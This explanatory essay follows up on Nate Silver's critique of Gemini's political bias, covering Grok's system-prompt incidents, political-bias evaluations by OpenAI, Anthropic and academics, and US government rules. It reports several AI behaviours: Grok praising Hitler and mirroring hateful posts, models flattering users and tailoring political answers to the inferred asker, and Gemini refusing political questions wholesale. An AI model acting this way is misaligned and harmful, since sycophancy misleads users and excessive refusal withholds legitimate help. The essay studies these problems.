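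## How Silver's claims have fared since 2024

In February 2024 Silver guessed that Gemini was several months from being ready, while Hassabis expected its ability to generate pictures of people to return within a few weeks. Silver's guess was better, as Google began restoring this feature in late August, six months after the pause, along with a new image model, Imagen 3. According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, paying users who wrote in English got it first.

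Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, listed unspecified technical improvements, better sets of test requests, red-teaming and "clear product principles". Much of that list is testing, which fits Silver's view that routine testing would have caught the fault. Google also promised that users would stay "in control of the creative process" and could ask for changes to a picture they didn't like. Silver had asked for this kind of alignment with the user. But Google did not say in the announcement whether the chatbot still added words to people's requests. The new prohibitions on photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of children, and gory or sexual scenes deal with other dangers.

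Google seems to have dealt with political opinions by having Gemini withhold them. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and pressed each one up to five times when it declined to answer. Gemini was the only one that consistently refused. Refusing is even-handed, but Raghavan had named excessive caution as one of the two faults Google needed to fix.

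Complaints about bias continued in 2026. Wynton Hall, who wrote a book on AI and politics, asked Gemini which US senators had made statements that violated its hate speech policies, and it named several Republicans and no Democrats. Fox News reviewed a recording of the exchange. Google replied that chatbots' answers "aren't always perfect" and that surveys put Gemini among the least biased models. Hall's result is weak evidence about Gemini's politics, because it comes from one request and a policy that covers remarks about transgender people will flag more Republicans even if applied fairly. The two Democrats whom Fox offered as examples of inflammatory rhetoric weren't senators, so Gemini could not have named them. Hall's better example concerns Amazon, whose assistant Alexa in 2024 gave users reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but declined to give reasons to vote for Donald Trump.

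Any damage the episode did to trust in Google is hard to see in the number of people who use Gemini. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), published in August, also reports that the app makes more than 150 million images a day. Use is only a rough sign of trust, because Google can offer Gemini to people who already have its phones, and someone may use a chatbot for homework without trusting it on politics. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Users also tended to put more trust in models that the researchers had prompted to be neutral.

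### Grok and the opposite slant

Silver blamed Gemini's behavior on Google's choices. The clearest evidence that a company can choose its chatbot's politics came from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers users publicly on X.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the xAI statement quoted by IT-Online. According to Grok's own output, the instruction was to accept the narrative as real, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source on this. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that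 xAI promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

The July changes were official. In June, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that Grok then told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

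Reporters at The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 questions from an opinion-research center under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 under the May prompt, but answered under the July prompt that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment on Silver's claim.

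Musk's control was far from complete, however. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that about a third of Grok's answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. But Musk sometimes got the answer he wanted. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, he apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that Grok named low fertility instead the next day.

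He presumably did not want what happened on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update that accidentally restored old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Its engineers ran tests to find which lines were responsible, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the three they identified. In them, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which Grok did even when the post was hateful.

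This explanation resembles Raghavan's. In both cases the company wrote a general instruction and got a result it had not wanted, though it could have predicted trouble. In xAI's case, the tone of some posts on X was well known. Grok was not "behaving exactly as instructed" when it praised Hitler, because nobody had told it to, but the incident was not just a technical accident either, because xAI had written the instructions.

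Other owners have tried to build conservative chatbots from the start, the kind of choice Thompson hoped open models would give people. Brookings tested two. Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, scored far right on both quizzes and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, but it contradicted itself on 42.5 percent of the questions and sometimes garbled the answer options. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, scored on the left even though it cited a few mostly conservative outlets.

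### What a test of political bias can show

When Silver likened Gemini's politics to those of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, he assumed that a chatbot has a political position and that a few of its answers reveal it. Researchers often look for that position with the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The possible responses range from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The answers give a position on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

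In January 2024, just before the Gemini episode, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues examined how well this works with language models (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). They first gave ten models the quiz without insisting on an answer. Every model often failed to pick an option, and several almost never picked one. In 95 of a sample of 100 such replies, the model stressed that it could not have opinions. Gemini's evasiveness was therefore normal for the time, although most chatbots would presumably have answered a question as easy as whether Hitler was worse than some tweets.

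The researchers then forced two of the models to choose an answer, and varied the wording of the question. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Its answers conflicted in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. The most extreme rewording shifted its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, both models' positions reversed on about a third of the statements. The problem persists in newer models. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tried 300 combinations of wording, language and answer format on eight models and found that the results still depended heavily on these choices.

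A screenshot shows how a model answered one wording on one occasion, so it can support only a narrow claim. Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims, about how a model behaves in a particular kind of use, rather than global ones about its values. Silver's replication of the Hitler answer supports a local claim quite well. His line about San Francisco is a global claim, and a handful of screenshots can't place a model's politics that precisely. They may still show correctly which way it leans. In the rewording experiment, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass however the researchers phrased the question, and most of the models Chatterjee tested leaned the same way on average.

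Developers have since built tests closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, describes about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for instance, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security and humanitarian concerns, and the charged conservative one begins by saying that the country "is being invaded". A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

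- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed more bias in response to charged liberal questions than to charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed political bias, but that figure covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

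OpenAI tested only its own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) also covers competitors and more closely resembles the test that Mowshowitz improvised on Gemini. It uses 1,350 pairs of matching requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays supporting Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helps equally well with both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 97 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 96, two Claude models with 95 and 94, GPT-5 with 89 and Meta's Llama 4 with 66.

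Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but its own models did not score highest, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement among human graders. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic tested Gemini and GPT-5 without a system prompt, while Claude had one that asked for even-handedness. The 97 percent is good evidence that the underlying model no longer argues for one side and lectures the other, as Gemini did in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the app, where Google can add its own instructions.

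Grok's 96 percent need not contradict the Times's findings, because the two tests measure different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties and still give conservative answers when asked for its own views. Political quizzes also give conflicting results for Grok. In Brookings' tests it had moved right on the Political Compass, while a quiz from the Pew Research Center classed it as an "establishment liberal". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the published evidence on Grok's politics mixed.

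Brookings objected that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed too little about their tests for anyone to tell how the companies had developed them or whether outsiders had audited them. This criticism applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which published its requests and grading instructions. Independent researchers produced two substantial tests in 2026, and the results of both suggest that a chatbot's political slant depends partly on who seems to be asking.

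In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six models, including one of Google's. On the 500 questions that most divided Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. A sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent. The share had less room to rise than to fall, but Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models were already tailoring their answers to the person they assumed was asking. When they asked the models who was probably asking the question without the added sentence, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and the models mostly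 predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. So the left lean that Silver noticed is real, but some of it may be due to this tailoring.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 longer conversations, in which a scripted user revealed a political view in small talk before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with whoever was asking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but did not adopt their views. Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers, whereas an older version had accommodated both. Google's Gemma 4, an open model related to Gemini, refused all users. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, which suggests that their restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability. Five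 of the six also kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of the user's views, so the failure that Silver publicized has become rare.

These results are a problem for even-handedness as a working standard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests vary the request but include no information about the user, so a system can pass them while treating liberals and conservatives differently. A system that tells each user what he or she wants to hear is arguably aligned with users in the sense Silver meant when he complained about Gemini's Vikings. It would also give two people opposite answers on abortion without either of them knowing.

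### Government rules and published values

Silver wanted regulators to take an interest if Google would not explain itself. The federal government eventually took an interest, but as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites a model, clearly Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and blames this on diversity requirements that took priority over accuracy. Trump thus agreed with Silver that the pictures were not an accident. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately.

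ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarizes the second principle as a rule that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments. The rule covers only intentional encoding, so if Brin was right that Google did not know why Gemini leaned left, Gemini's written answers in 2024 would have complied, though the instruction behind its pictures probably would not have.

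The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance in December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It directs companies that want federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Because the result of a bias test depends heavily on its wording, a company that chooses its own test has a lot of influence over its score.

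Brookings has a more basic objection, which is that the order counts "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among its examples of ideological bias. A chatbot that treats systemic racism as real could therefore fail a test of neutrality while one that denies it passes. On this view, the state has replaced Google's preferences with its own and called them neutral. The government's best reply is that any buyer may specify what it wants without binding anyone else. That is partly right, but companies may find it cheaper to change a model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government. Brookings found no sign of this in 2025. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered its quizzes were as far left as before.

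A company can also publish its intended values and let people judge it by them, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Timoneda notes that the December 2025 version's rules on politics included "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published in October, OpenAI rearranged the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a person's instructions are normally the best guide to what he or she wants, so someone who asks for Vikings should get them.

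A document like this would have shortened the argument over Gemini, much of which was about what Google had intended, but it cannot guarantee how a model behaves. GPT-5.5 still mirrored its users' politics in Timoneda's experiment, which he ran while the December rules were in force. Those rules did not cover how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed.

### Silver on AI and persuasion

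In ChinaTalk's interview *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, about a year after publishing his 2024 book *On the Edge*, Silver doubted that AI would become extremely persuasive. He argued that people will distrust what a machine writes and that they adapt to any trick that works, just as they learn to ignore a fundraising email after seeing it a hundred times. If he is right, the most alarming interpretation of the Gemini affair, that a company could use a chatbot to convert the public, is less plausible.

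The comparison with email is imperfect because a chatbot writes a different message for each person and can answer objections. Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and others in which they changed people's candidate preferences. Those effects are large enough to matter in a close election, though well short of mind control.

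Silver was more worried that people would treat AI as "oracular". He mentioned users whom ChatGPT had encouraged to think they had discovered a new law of physics, and said chatbots are "very smart at flattering you." He uses them himself, for instance to help write code for a football model, where he knows enough to tell whether the answer works. He expects them to be less reliable on political questions, partly because politics keeps changing, and users can't check those answers in the same way.
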